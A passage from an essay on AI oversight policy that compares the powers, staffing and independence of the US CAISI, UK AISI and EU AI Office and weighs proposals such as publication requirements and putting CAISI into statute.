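| Expertise | strong but very small team | more than 100 technical staff | 125 staff of all kinds in late 2025, with the lowest pay of the three |
| Power over developers | none of its own, though its parent department controls exports | none | can demand information, evaluate models, impose fines and order a model's withdrawal through the Commission |
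| Political control | NIST's director and, informally, the White House | ministers | European Commission |
| Outside scrutiny | few published results since June 2026 | regular public reports | EU courts can review fines |

UK AISI has influence through its skill, despite having no legal powers. Transformer points out that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several of UK AISI's findings but none from CAISI. Some of CAISI's findings may be secret, so this isn't a fair measure of the two teams' abilities, but it does show that companies listen to UK AISI. Other parts of the British government listen too, such as the cyber defense agency that issued advice after the Zero Energy test.

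UK AISI sits inside a government department, and in the summer its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. It is at least as close to political power as CAISI is under its new arrangement. The important difference is that UK AISI regularly publishes its findings, including results that embarrass companies it depends on for access.

Its main weakness is that a developer can refuse to cooperate. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he wanted to make the companies' testing commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Two years later, Britain still has no such law.

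Those who want a bill argue that Britain shouldn't have to rely on the goodwill of a few American companies, especially as their models become more dangerous. Others would rather get an international agreement first, because a British law alone might lead developers to release their models elsewhere. A narrow law could meet part of this objection by guaranteeing UK AISI access to models before release and protecting its right to publish, but leaving decisions about blocking a model to ministers or a regulator.

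The EU's AI Act already connects tests to decisions. If an evaluation gives the Commission serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules on general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to €600 million.

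The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on August 2, 2026, so it has had little time to build an enforcement record. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened a formal case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would produce a fine in the summer of 2028, when the model in question would be long out of date. The Commission may get faster results by threatening a fine than by imposing one, but only if companies believe its staff could prove a violation.

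The argument that industry's hold on talent weakens accountability is therefore strongest for Europe. The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the three bodies but the lowest pay, and a company could dispute every technical step of a case against it. But in the US, CAISI's specialists were skilled enough to contribute much more in June than the government let them.

### Talent, authority or independence first?

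People who would hire experts first can point out that technical skill already gets results. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, even though CAISI couldn't have ordered it to. Governments can also find legal powers quickly in an emergency, as the Commerce Department did, but building a good team takes years.

Skill also matters more once a government starts blocking models. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. On average it would flag

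5 × 0.80 = 4 dangerous models and 95 × 0.10 = 9.5 safe ones,

so about 70 percent of the blocked models would be safe. If better testers reduced the false alarms to 2 percent, the share would fall to 32 percent. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real whenever dangerous models are rare. A government that gave weak testers the power to block releases would probably lose industry's cooperation and the public's support fairly soon.

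The best argument for starting with authority is that CAISI already has good people, but nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has to listen to them. Authority also helps build capacity. Anthropic promised more access and computing power after the government had taken its best models offline, and good candidates may prefer a job where their findings have consequences. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order rules out mandatory licensing but already creates much of what a mandatory system would need, because it sets up a government benchmark for dangerous abilities.

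The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposed new legal powers shortly before the June episode. It argued that companies could voluntarily give CAISI a few weeks with each important new model, and that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool for later administrations. Its fear of political misuse looks well founded after the government's action against Anthropic, a company the administration was already fighting. But the government took that action without any new law. A statute with clear thresholds and a right of appeal could have made it harder for officials to single out one company.

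Supporters of independence can cite the 737 MAX as their main example. The FAA had engineers and the power to ground planes, but managers overruled specialists in Boeing's favor. More expertise or authority doesn't help much if the same officials can ignore the findings and keep them secret. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to check the NSA's classified tests, while government agencies would still make the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of industry than of the government.

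Independence also has drawbacks. A completely separate institute could publish excellent reports that ministers don't read, and it might lose access to classified knowledge about weapons and attacks. UK AISI gets much of its influence from being inside the government.

Which of the three should come first depends on the government. Britain would gain most from a legal right of access, and the EU from more technical staff at better pay. For the US, I'd start with publication, because it requires no extra hiring, could begin immediately, and would let Congress judge whether CAISI deserves more money and power.

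### Putting CAISI into law

The Commerce Department created CAISI and could close it or change its duties without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the center in law and require a study of whether it needs more powers and whether it should move to another part of the department or become a separate agency within it. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license auditors, and would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the department.

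A legal basis would help CAISI recruit and make it harder to abolish, but might not have prevented any of the problems of 2026. Officials could still block its reports or ignore its tests unless Congress also required CAISI to publish its findings, except for dangerous details, and required decision-makers to explain in writing why they rejected its advice. Requiring written explanations would be especially useful in a case like Fable 5, because officials could still act within hours and give their reasons a week or two later.

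Some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department and into the Department of Energy, State or War, according to Transformer. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Energy looks like the best candidate, since it has supercomputers and long experience with dangerous secrets. The Department of War also knows a lot about security, but it buys AI models and has called Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company would have little reason to expect the department's testers to be neutral. Any move would disrupt a very small team for months.

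Congress isn't likely to do any of this quickly. Bullock told Transformer that lawmakers may not act until an accident or a frightening new AI ability suddenly makes them want a much stronger CAISI.
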